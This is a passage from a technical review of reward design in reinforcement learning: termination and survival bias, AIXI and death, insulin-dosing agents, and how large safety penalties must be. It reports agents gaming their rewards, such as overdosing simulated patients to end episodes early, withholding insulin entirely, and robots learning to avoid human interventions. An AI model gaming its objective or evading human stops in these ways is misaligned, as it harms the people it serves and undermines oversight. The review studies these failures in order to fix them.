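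The experiment compared the formulas on five small grid worlds, with three random seeds and 20 test episodes per seed. In *Empty* and *DoorKey*, an episode can end early only at the goal. In the other three, it can also end early at a wrong door or in lava. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
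|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive formula | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative formula | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative reward, nothing learned | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral formula | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

With the positive formula, episodes ran to the time limit in every world. With the constant negative reward, the agent solved *Empty* without demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop the penalties. In *GoToDoor*, where opening any of four doors ends the episode but only the red one counts as success, the same reward led the agent to the nearest door. The absorbing-state repair also did poorly in *GoToDoor*, although Jena and colleagues tested their own variant, which used a different learning algorithm from the original.

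The neutral formula fails on some tasks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) compared eight formulas on six simulated control tasks. On three walking or hopping robots whose episodes end when they fall, the neutral formula scored about 0, on a scale where 1 roughly matches the expert, while the positive formula scored between 1.01 and 1.10. Kostrikov and colleagues had described a likely reason. Early in training, the classifier easily distinguishes the agent's behavior from the expert's, so a formula that can take either sign gives mostly negative rewards, and the agent learns to end the episode by falling.

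Two of the six tasks, HalfCheetah and Reacher, have episodes of fixed length. All eight formulas did about equally well on these tasks, scoring between 1.09 and 1.11 on one and between 0.89 and 0.92 on the other, as would be expected if the sign matters mainly through episode length. One always-positive formula, which never gave less than 1 per step, failed on the four-legged Ant. Wang and Li suspect that such a large reward for poor imitation harms early training.

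### A pair of tests

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, isolates the bias with two tasks that differ only in the sign of the reward. The agent can alternate between two states for up to 10 steps, or move to a third state and end the episode. Every step gives +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy is to keep alternating in EarlyTerm+ and to end the episode early in EarlyTerm−.

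Each algorithm was run with 15 random seeds, and its return was compared with that of a random policy and an expert. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while a third did the reverse. Testing on only one of the tasks would therefore have made a biased implementation look as good as the expert.

A method that learns a reward function by comparing pairs of behaviour fragments performed anywhere from random to expert level, depending on the seed. The fragments in each pair were the same length, and in these tasks fragments of the same length always have equal reward. The comparisons therefore gave no information about which behaviour was better, and the agent kept its random initial reward function.

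### The bias in work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now know about the bias but still have to correct for it by hand. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) train simulated road users to drive like people. A car's episode ends when it crashes or leaves the road. The classifier is usually right, so the average reward under the neutral formula is negative, and the cars tend to end their episodes as fast as they can. An earlier version of the method added 5 to every reward. This made the cars' incentive to survive depend on the classifier, because a better classifier gives lower rewards, which offset more of the 5.

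The newer method recalculates the added constant during training so that the average reward stays at a chosen target. With the same driving model, this cut the share of motor vehicles that collided from 1.09 to 0.67 per cent on one dataset and from 1.38 to 0.70 per cent on another. It didn't always make the driving more lifelike, since on the second dataset the average distance between a simulated car and its real counterpart after ten seconds grew from 8.5 to 9.1 metres. When Konstantinidis and colleagues varied the target from 1 to 39, higher values generally made the cars more robust, but beyond a certain point they followed the real paths less closely. The best target was 9 for one dataset and 33 for the other.

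Robot arms need the opposite correction, because their episodes end when they succeed. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, note that positive learned rewards give an agent a reason to "stay alive" and never finish. They subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, so that all are negative. *HuMBLE* (2026), on robots that learn to move from human motion, adds a positive constant at each step to discourage early endings. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, choose the sign task by task. They give a simulated aircraft negative rewards in the landing task, because episodes there usually end in success. They use positive rewards in two fixed-length tasks and call the choice arbitrary.

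Ending an episode can act as a penalty even when the designer assigns none. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies robots that learn from a human who can stop them. In one test, an intervention ended the episode but carried no reward or penalty. The robot still learned to put avoiding interventions above everything else, and its success rate fell sharply, because ending the episode meant losing all later reward. The remedy was to treat the stop as a *truncation*, meaning that the episode ends but the learning algorithm still counts the estimated value of the next state. The same remedy suits a simulator that stops at every safety violation, provided the real task would continue afterwards.

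### Why adding a constant can change the best policy

Adding a constant c to every reward, such as the α in the signed margin, does not change the best policy when episodes have a fixed length. The same is true when a task never ends, because every return rises by c/(1 − γ). When the policy affects how long an episode lasts, however, a positive c adds more to the return of longer episodes, which can change the ranking of policies. For example, at γ = 0.99, raising α by 0.1 increases the value of continuing an episode by up to 10.

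The shaping theorem leads to the same conclusion. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that adding c to every reward is the same as giving every state the potential c/(γ − 1). But the theorem requires terminal states to have potential zero, so the final step would have to receive c/(1 − γ) instead of c, which is 100 times as much at γ = 0.99. The difference is what an absorbing state with a reward of c per step would add.

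Adding a constant to the reward can also disrupt learning when it doesn't change the best policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) describes this problem in PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. One standard implementation caps the combined size of the updates to the policy and to the estimates of future reward. Adding c to every reward shifts those estimates by c/(1 − γ), and the large corrections use up most of the cap, so the policy hardly learns. Part of the fix was to give the policy and the estimates separate networks with separate caps.

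### An ideal agent that seeks or avoids death

The effect occurs even in an agent that makes no mistakes, so imperfect learning cannot be its only cause. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that weighs up every environment a computer program could generate, and which no real computer could run.

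Some of those programs get stuck and never produce a next observation, and no general method can filter them out. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1, which makes them a *semimeasure* rather than a proper probability distribution. Suppose an action leads to one observation with probability 0.6, to another with probability 0.3, and to no observation with the remaining probability of 0.1. An agent that observes nothing can do nothing further, so Martin and colleagues interpret the 0.1 as the agent's probability of dying.

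To value an action, the agent multiplies each possible future reward by its probability and adds up the results. The missing 0.1, which is the probability of death, adds nothing to the sum. They prove that death is therefore equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever, although nobody specified that reward. This makes death the worst outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, but subtracting 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, makes it the best. They also prove that an agent that knows its true environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative, provided some other action has positive value, and takes any action leading to certain death when rewards are negative.

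They suggest that negative rewards might serve as a tripwire, since an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it became a threat, though they add that such an agent would itself be a safety risk. Another problem is that an agent that has to learn about its environment can never observe its own death. Each risk it survives makes the environment look safer, so its estimate of the danger on the path it follows tends to zero even when the danger is real.

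### What changes when the sign depends on the state

Under the sign rule, the rewards encourage the agent to stay in states with a risk up to α and to leave states with a higher risk. This resembles the neutral formula, but Jena and colleagues' argument against looping does not carry over. Their argument requires the loop to include a wrong action, which incurs a penalty of R, whereas a loop over safe floor contains no violation to offset the +1 rewards.

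Termination bias is weaker than under an always-negative reward, as long as the agent can retreat somewhere safe. At γ = 0.99, an agent that spends m steps above the limit before reaching a safe spot and staying there has a return of 100 × (2γᵐ − 1). This is better than ending the episode if the safe spot is within about 70 steps. When α is so low that no state counts as safe, only reaching the goal can give a higher return than ending the episode early. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can end its episode in one step by falling down the stairs, with a reward of −1. If the dock gives a reward of 5 and is six steps away, driving there has a return of about −1.14, so falling is the better policy.

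The absorbing-state repair also works for a threshold rule. A docked robot is safe, so the designer can keep giving it +1 for each remaining step of the 20 in the worked example. At α = 0.5 the best return is still 25, by route B, but the robot can now collect the idle-step rewards after docking instead of before. Even slight discounting then makes leaving at once the best policy. At α = 0.3 the robot also stops waiting, but it still takes route C, because the repair doesn't change how the sign rule treats the size of a violation.

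## Blood glucose control: a risk penalty that favoured early failure

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years, while too much can lower glucose enough to quickly cause coma or death. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that sets the dose. In the studies below, the program is a reinforcement learning agent and the patient is a computer simulation. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre).

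### From a glucose reading to a risk number

Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, built their reward on the Magni risk function, which dates from 2007. It converts a glucose reading b into a risk:

risk(b) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

Papers print this formula differently, so anyone copying it should check it first. The version above comes from *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025). It gives 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, as Fox and colleagues say it should. Fox and colleagues' own paper prints the first constant as 3.35506 and multiplies only the logarithm by it. That formula gives 553 at 70 mg/dL and has its minimum near 3 mg/dL, a fatal level. The risks they report are mostly in single digits, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula. *Evaluation of blood glucose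 level control in type 1 diabetic patients* (Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa, 2022) has the brackets right but keeps 3.35506, which gives 22 at 70 mg/dL. *Diabetes Lifestyle Medicine Treatment Assistance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also has 3.35506, and labels the glucose as mmol/L, a unit 18 times as large, for which the constants don't work.

The other common measure is the Kovatchev risk index, which some papers name after Clarke:

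risk(b) = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln b)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

| Glucose (mg/dL) | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 140 | 180 | 280 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magni risk | 129.4 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 56.3 |
| Kovatchev risk | 59.1 | 22.5 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 7.7 | 29.3 | 57.0 |

The Magni and Kovatchev risk scales both rise faster on the low side, but they differ at the ends of the target range. On the Magni scale, a glucose level of 70 mg/dL is about seven times as risky as 180 mg/dL, while on the Kovatchev scale the two are almost equally risky.

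### Why crashing the patient could pay

Fox and colleagues set the reward to the negative of the Magni risk, with five-minute steps and γ = 0.99. This reward is never positive, so it creates the termination bias described in the previous section. An episode stops early when glucose reaches an extreme value, and an agent that controls insulin can cause this by overdosing. Viroonluecha and colleagues observed this when they used the negative of the Kovatchev risk as the reward. The agent injected more insulin, and the patient's glucose crashed.

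As a rough calculation, suppose glucose falls from 70 to 50, then to 30, then to just under 10 mg/dL, where the episode ends. The discounted Magni risk of those four readings is about 600. Staying at 280 mg/dL forever adds a risk of 25 per step, for a discounted total of 2,500. Continuing forever at an average risk of 6.5, the median that Fox's trained agents reached, gives a total of 650. The incentive to end the episode by crashing is therefore strongest early in training, when the agent controls glucose badly, and it nearly vanishes for a competent agent.

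To remove the incentive, Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for ending an episode below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. This is well over the total penalty of roughly 40,000 that would build up if the worst reading between those limits lasted forever. In a test on six patients, the added penalty cut the share of runs with a catastrophic failure, defined as glucose dropping below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent.

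The full experiment used the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Its 30 virtual patients are ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. Meals varied randomly in time and size. The agent received four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses but, in the main version, no information about meals. Each patient had a separate agent, trained three times and tested on 3,000 simulated days in ten-day runs.

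One baseline was a PID controller, a standard design that sets the dose from the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The other, the basal-bolus controller, imitates a careful person who calculates a dose for each meal. The table gives medians, except for the failure rate.

| Controller | Told about meals | Magni risk | Time in range | Time below 70 | Failed runs |
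|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 0.12% |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| Basal-bolus | Yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.6% | 0.26% |
| PID | Yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 0.00% |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

The low failure rates depended on the termination penalty and also on which saved version of each agent the researchers tested, because performance swung up and down during training. With the last version, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. With the version that had the lowest risk on validation data, nearly a fifth did. The rate fell to 0.07 per cent only when the researchers first discarded every version that had let glucose drop below 30 mg/dL in validation.

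### The patient who never got insulin

The penalty produced a different failure for one virtual patient, adolescent#002. This is the only patient in the simulator whose glucose stays under 1,000 mg/dL for ten days without any insulin. The agent could therefore guarantee avoiding the penalty by never giving insulin, and it reliably learned to do that. The patient's glucose was above 180 mg/dL for 97 per cent of the time.

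Fox and colleagues blame the gap between the penalty and the ordinary rewards. Leaving glucose at 400 mg/dL forever adds up to about 5,600 in discounted risk. A dosing policy with more than a 6 per cent chance of soon ending the episode would have a higher expected total, even if its control were otherwise perfect. An agent still learning to dose will often exceed 6 per cent.

The problem went away when the researchers fine-tuned an agent already trained on another patient. Adolescent#002 then spent 39 per cent of the time above 180 mg/dL. For fine-tuning, they also dropped the termination penalty and added 100 to every reward, which makes the reward positive between about 36 and 573 mg/dL. This replaces termination bias with survival bias. Survival bias made the vacuum cleaner waste time, but keeping a patient alive is a task with no end point, so here the bias mostly encourages the right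 behaviour. Across all patients, the fine-tuned agents failed in 0.22 per cent of runs, against 0.07 per cent for agents trained from scratch. The two groups also differed in their starting point and length of training, so the change of reward may not be the reason.

### Time in range as a reward

Fox and colleagues also tried rewarding time in range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They preferred the Magni risk because it led to less hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), though they give no figures for the comparison.

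A time-in-range reward is close to the sign rule. The Kovatchev index reaches 100 at both 20 and 600 mg/dL. With 100 as the maximum, a limit of α = 0.078 classifies almost exactly the readings outside 70 to 180 mg/dL as violations. No single limit on the Magni scale can do this, because a limit that allows 70 mg/dL also allows 280 mg/dL.

Viroonluecha and colleagues chose a reward of this type deliberately, objecting that a termination penalty is one more number to tune and has to suit the expected length of an episode. Their agent got 1 for each step in range, 0 for each step outside it, and −100 if glucose left the band from 10 to 1,000. It kept patients in range 73 per cent of the time, about the same as Fox's agent. Each patient had 20 ten-day tests, and none left the wide band. Besides changing the reward, they had the agent act less often, every 45 minutes for adults instead of every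 three minutes, so that it could see the effect of a dose before choosing the next one, which they call the key to effective learning.

Such a reward does not reflect severity. Steps at 190 and 40 mg/dL both earn 0, although their Magni risks are 5 and 84. Inside the range, a patient staying near 72 earns as much as one at 110, although a slightly late meal could push the first into hypoglycaemia. Viroonluecha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report risk indices alongside time in range. In Fox's results, the PID controller and the reinforcement learning agent that both received meal information differed by less than one percentage point in time in range, but the PID controller had almost twice the risk.

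Time in range can also make an early death look like good control. In their first tests, Viroonluecha and colleagues ended an episode whenever glucose left 70 to 350 mg/dL. They compared a constant reward of 1 per step with a reward equal to the negative of the Kovatchev risk, with an added penalty for termination. For one child, they tested both rewards with the same learning algorithm and gave the agent only the latest glucose reading. With the constant reward, episodes averaged 234 minutes, with 55 per cent of the time in range. With the risk-based reward, they averaged 43 minutes, with 92 per cent in range. That percentage was high because the patient was in range until the agent drove glucose too low, within an hour.

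The two kinds of measure often agree. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) found that trained policies with more time in range generally had lower risk and steadier glucose too. In one exception, involving simulated type 2 patients without a pump, adding a filter that steers one algorithm away from dangerous doses raised time in range by 4.5 percentage points but also raised glucose variability by 4.4 points.

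Some rewards restore part of the information about severity by using several bands. *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Structured Cyclic MDPs* (2026) weights time below 70 by −3, time above 250 by −2 and time between 180 and 250 by −1, though a reading of 65 still gets the same penalty as one of 30. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes two rewards for a glucose task. The first penalises readings far outside the range much more heavily than those just outside. The second is purely financial and charges a flat amount for each step of hypoglycaemia and 2.5 times as much for each unit of insulin, so an agent would accept two steps of hypoglycaemia to save one unit.

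### Fixed and scaled penalties for ending early

Designers still add termination penalties, but they have changed the ordinary rewards. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of up to 1 per step, with the full amount between 100 and 140 mg/dL. (The coefficients in the printed formula have to be divided by 100 for the reward to be continuous across glucose bands.) The penalty is 20 for ending an episode below 39 mg/dL and 10 for ending it above 400, so even the larger penalty equals only 20 steps at full reward.

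*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) uses a penalty that looks far larger. The reward is −15,000 when glucose is at or below 39 mg/dL and 10 × (100 − Kovatchev risk) otherwise. A perfect step therefore earns 1,000, and the reward stays positive up to about 600 mg/dL. The penalty cancels the reward from only 15 perfect steps, or 75 minutes. If the episode also ends there, the agent loses its future rewards, which at γ = 0.99 could be worth up to 100,000. Most of the deterrent would then come from losing those rewards rather than from the penalty.

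This reward trained a conventional agent, and two language models then learned to imitate its doses and explain them in plain words. The results don't support Sarkar's claim that the penalty forces the agent to dose very conservatively when glucose is falling. The agent's failure rate, counting glucose below 40 or above 600, was 2.79 per cent in adults and 4.93 per cent in adolescents, compared with 0.35 and 0 per cent for standard therapy with announced meals and simulated human error. The better of the two language models failed less often than the agent, at 1.60 and 1.48 per cent. Sarkar suggests that turning doses into text smooths out extreme ones, but a separate safety layer also caps the language models' doses and blocks extra insulin when glucose is low and falling fast.

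Kwon and colleagues scale the penalty instead. An episode ends when blood glucose falls below 10 or rises above 600 mg/dL, and the agent then loses 2 for every step that remained. In a one-day training episode of 288 steps, the penalty is 576 at the start, 288 halfway through and 24 with an hour left. The penalties an agent avoids by ending the episode early shrink at the same rate, so the termination penalty stays in proportion to them and doesn't need retuning when the episode length changes. The rate is also in line with the other rewards, since an agent that leaves a patient untreated at 600 mg/dL loses about 2.1 per step.

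With Fox's fixed penalty, a 1 per cent chance of an immediate crash carries an expected penalty of 1,000 at any time of day, as much as 40 steps at 70 mg/dL. This encourages caution, and for adolescent#002 it made the agent too cautious to treat the patient at all. With the scaled penalty, the same risk carries 5.8 at the start of the day and 0.24 in the last hour. Insulin acts slowly, so the harm from a late overdose might not appear before the episode ends. The agent in Kwon and colleagues' simulator observes the time of day, so if training always started at the same hour, it could in principle learn to be careless towards the end. The reward's two-hour risk forecast works against this, as does the simulator's block on insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL.

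A penalty at 10 mg/dL also does little to distinguish a reading of 75 from one of 65, since both are far from ending the episode, so caution around 70 has to come mainly from the graded risk.

### Evidence from simulated patients

All of these results come from simulations. Fox and colleagues warn that their simulation may not capture how patients differ or how their bodies change over time. It also leaves out eating, the most common remedy for low glucose, so some of the catastrophic failures would be manageable in real life. Rare failures are also easy to miss in testing. The study's fine-tuned agents failed in 20 of 9,000 test runs, but the first five test seeds, which covered more than 12 years of simulated time, contained no failures.

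An algorithm that controls one virtual patient's blood glucose well may do worse on others. Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe learning algorithms on one patient per group and tested them on the other nine. For seven of the algorithms, time in range fell by between 8 and 13 percentage points. It didn't fall for the eighth, but was only 37 per cent on the patient that algorithm was trained on.

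*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) replaces the UVA/Padova virtual patients with glucose models learned from the records of 25 real people, because the virtual patients don't show the full variability of real behaviour. Its best agent kept glucose in range 85 per cent of the time. But the agent advises on meals as well as insulin, and the test assumes that patients follow every recommendation.

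## How large the penalty must be, and why minus one can be too small

The termination penalty in the glucose study was large enough to outweigh any later penalties an agent could avoid by harming the patient enough to end the episode. The sign rule's −1 is not guaranteed to be large enough. Whether it keeps the robot vacuum cleaner off the stairs depends on the other rewards available to the robot, but under some assumptions one can calculate a penalty that always works.

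### A penalty that is always large enough

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive such a penalty. In their example, a car is heading for a pedestrian too fast to stop in time. It hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. They call such a state *irrecoverable*. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state. Designers can usually say what counts as a violation, but they would need to know the system's physics to list the irrecoverable states. The penalty therefore has to make the agent avoid those states too.

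The derivation assumes that actions have predictable results and that a violation follows within H steps of entering an irrecoverable state. For the car, H is at most the number of steps it needs to stop. The failed state is absorbing and gives a reward of −C on every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

At best, an unsafe action brings r_max for H steps and −C for ever after, which is worth

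[r_max × (1 − γᴴ) − C × γᴴ] / (1 − γ)

At worst, a safe action followed by more safe actions brings r_min for ever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). Every safe action is worth more than every unsafe one if the first amount is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ gives

r_max − r_max × γᴴ − C × γᴴ < r_min

and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The required penalty grows with H, because discounting shrinks later penalties. It also grows as r_min falls, because a safe path could then be worth less.

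Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. An episode ends when the robot falls or, for one of them, when its head touches the ground. Three of these tasks normally give a bonus for every step the robot stays up, which the researchers removed so that it wouldn't also discourage falling. Their algorithm learns a model of how the robot moves, uses it to predict 10 steps ahead, and recalculates C from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far. Averaged over five runs, it earned at least about as much reward as four other safe methods, with a fraction of their violations. When the researchers set C by hand, larger values led to fewer violations but slower learning.

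The robots still committed some violations because the agent has to learn its model from experience. Thomas and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee for imperfect models, in which the agent evaluates each action by the worst outcome its model allows. In the experiments they averaged over the model's predictions instead, because they found this worked better, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

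### Applying the bound to the sign rule

Under the sign rule alone, r_max is 1 and r_min is −1, so the bound becomes C > 2/γᴴ − 1.

| | H = 1 | H = 10 | H = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.22 | 4.74 | 387 |
| γ = 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 2.31 |
| γ = 0.999 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

Every value is above 1 (the one shown as 1.00 is 1.002), because γᴴ is below 1 whenever H is at least 1. A rule that gives −1 for both warnings and failures therefore never meets the bound. Raising the weight w doesn't help, because w multiplies both the +1 and the −1. If a rule gives rewards of ±10, the failure penalty must exceed 12.1 per step at γ = 0.99 and H = 10.

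Suppose the vacuum cleaner's risk score measures only its distance from the stairs, and the floor is wet. The robot can turn into a narrow passage beside the stairs, where it is safe but every tile is over the limit. Or it can slide across tiles under the limit for ten steps and then fall down the stairs. At γ = 0.99, staying in the passage forever is worth −100. Sliding is worth about −80.9, with 9.6 from the first ten steps and −90.4 from the −1 at every step after the fall, so the robot slides. With a penalty of 1.22 per step after the fall, sliding would be worth −100.8 and the robot would choose the passage.

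The bound is sufficient but not necessary, because it compares the worst possible safe path with the best possible unsafe one. In this example, a reward of −1 on every step after a fall would be enough if the safe path averaged better than about −0.81 per step, and on most floors the agent can retreat to somewhere below the limit.

The problem is larger in the many simulators that end the episode at a failure, because the agent then gets the −1 only once. Sliding would then be worth +8.7, and the robot would slide unless the safe path averaged at least +0.09 per step. A single penalty would have to be about 121 to match a penalty of 1.21 per step forever.

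Other rewards can miss the bound in the same way if they penalize a failure no more than the worst warning. A graded penalty is more likely to meet it. Suppose every safe state has a risk of at most 0.6 and a failure has a risk of 1. With α = 0.3, the hinge penalty subtracts at most 0.3 in a safe state and 0.7 after a failure. The bound at γ = 0.99 and H = 10 is then 0.33, which 0.7 easily exceeds, provided the agent keeps receiving that penalty after the failure. A designer can also keep the sign rule for warnings and give failures a separate, larger penalty.

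The penalty must be larger when outcomes are random. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch a bound for this case. They call an action safe if its probability of failure is below p when the agent acts as safely as it can afterwards, and unsafe if it leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. With the sign rule's rewards, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and p = 0.01, the penalty C has to exceed about 3.5 if q is 0.5, and about 24 if q is 0.1. The bound applies only if qγᴴ is greater than p, so unsafe actions must be clearly more dangerous than safe ones. Thomas and colleagues also remark that q can't be greater than p, which would rule this out. If two actions differ only slightly in risk, even a very large penalty separates them only slightly.

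### Clipped rewards in video games

Even if a designer chooses a large penalty, the learning algorithm may cut it to −1. Clipping rewards in this way became common with DQN, a program that learned to play many Atari video games with the same settings. In Pong, rewards range from −1 to +1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600 points. Larger rewards cause larger learning updates, so a learning rate that suits one game may not suit another. DQN therefore *clipped* every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which reduces whole-number rewards to their signs.

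Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) that an agent with clipped rewards usually maximises how often it scores instead of how much, which sometimes leads to qualitatively different behaviour. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), many Atari games happen to be designed so that collecting many rewards of any size works well, so clipping still tends to give good results.

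Clipping limited the penalty in a safety experiment from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). The experiment treated certain events in three Atari games as catastrophes, and a person blocked them during early training. In a comparison condition, nobody blocked the catastrophes, but the agent got a penalty after each one. In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was shooting one's own defensive barriers. The agent there learned with a version of DQN that clips rewards, so the penalty could be no larger than the reward for a single hit. With the experiment's γ of 0.99, two extra hits 60 steps later are worth about 1.09 now, more than the penalty.

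For Pong and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues used an algorithm without clipping and made the penalty larger than the best return their agents had achieved, by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 in Road Runner, so that no agent could gain overall by causing a catastrophe. In all three games, the penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, which caused more than 10,000 in each game, but the rate never seemed to settle at zero. Clipping therefore can't fully explain the continuing catastrophes in Space Invaders, especially as the agent didn't seem to use the one strategy in which shooting the barriers helps.

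In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Once the agent avoided catastrophes, it stopped seeing examples of them, and further training gradually overwrote what it had learned. The probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. In a test of this explanation, an agent whose catastrophic actions were still being blocked attempted 0.012 of them per episode while it was learning and 0.003 with learning switched off. When it also stopped choosing actions at random, it attempted none.

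*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in methods that estimate which states are safe. A safer policy produces fewer violations to learn from, so the estimates get worse, and eventually so does the policy. A large enough penalty makes the safe policy optimal, but the agent still has to learn and retain that policy.

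### Learning from rewards of any size

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed Pop-Art as a replacement for clipping. The algorithm tracks the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns the network has to predict, and trains the network on (return − μ)/σ. Each time μ or σ changes, it adjusts the network's last layer so that the predictions in the original units stay the same. Suppose μ is 0, σ is 1 and the network predicts 0.5. If some large returns move μ to 2 and σ to 10, the last layer must output −0.15, because 10 × (−0.15) + 2 = 0.5.

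The agent therefore maximises the original rewards again, and a penalty of 1,000 is once more a thousand times as bad as a penalty of 1. The numbers used in training still stay within limits. If each new return counts for one ten-thousandth of the running averages, every normalised return lies between −100 and 100.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained a single agent on 57 Atari games at once. The table gives the agent's median score over the games, where 0 per cent matches random play and 100 per cent matches a human player.

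| Rewards | Without Pop-Art | With Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original | 0.3% | 107.0% |

Without Pop-Art, the agent learned almost nothing from the original rewards. With it, the agent could learn from those rewards and so pursue the actual objective of these games, but its scores were about the same as with clipped rewards.

Saunders and colleagues suggest Pop-Art as a possible fix for their Space Invaders agent. They add that learning algorithms may still struggle with rewards that are extreme outliers, as penalties for rare catastrophes usually are.

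### When the penalty is too large

Large rewards can stop an ordinary algorithm from learning at all, so if a penalty of 121 is enough, raising it to a million could do harm. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a test on a simple game called Catch, with 12 random seeds. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which policy is best, but it cut a standard agent's score from 0.993 to 0.002. With Pop-Art, the agent scored 0.996 with the larger rewards. When the rewards were a thousandth of their normal size, the agent stayed near random play with or without Pop-Art.

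A very large penalty can also make the agent neglect the task. ICLR Blogposts' *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The agent gets +1 for each step the pole stays up. The added constraint is to keep the cart in the left quarter of the track, and the penalty is the cart's position multiplied by a weight. With a low weight, the agent ignores the constraint. At weights of 10 and 100, it first drives right to tip the pole left, then balances it. At a weight of 1,000,000, it still drives right to tip the pole but doesn't try to balance it afterwards, because the reward for one step of balancing is only a millionth of the penalty for one unit of position.

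The same article limits the average torque of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. At weights of 10 and 100, the robot applies no torque, so it satisfies the limit but doesn't move. A weight of 10 is therefore too large here, although it works on the cart. At weights of 0 and 0.00001, the robot runs with hectic steps and stumbles.

The right weight can differ even between two versions of one experiment. In the study that the article reproduces, a weight of 0.1 cut the runner's reward to −0.4, but in the reproduction a weight of 1 still left it at about 1,500. Both studies solved this by adjusting the weight during training, raising it while the average torque was over the limit and lowering it otherwise. The robot then walked well and stayed within the limit.

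Better algorithms haven't removed the problem. *SB-TRPO* (2025) finds that under a strict limit on violations, existing methods either exceed it or stay safe but perform the task extremely poorly.

### Introducing the penalty gradually

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, blame some of the instability on how suddenly penalties begin. Many methods penalise the agent only after its expected cost has passed the limit, so the learning signal changes abruptly there and training can swing back and forth across it. Their method, incrementally penalised PPO, starts earlier. If x is the expected cost minus the limit, the penalty is

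x, if x is 0 or more

a × (e^(x/a) − 1), if x is below 0

Below the limit the penalty is negative, so it acts as a bonus. With a = 0.5, the bonus is 0.09 when x is −0.1, 0.32 when x is −0.5 and almost exactly 0.5 when x is −5. The agent gains by moving slightly inside the limit but has almost no reason to retreat further, where it might be unable to do its job. The curve has the same slope just above and just below the limit. The sign rule instead jumps by 2 at the limit and is flat everywhere else.

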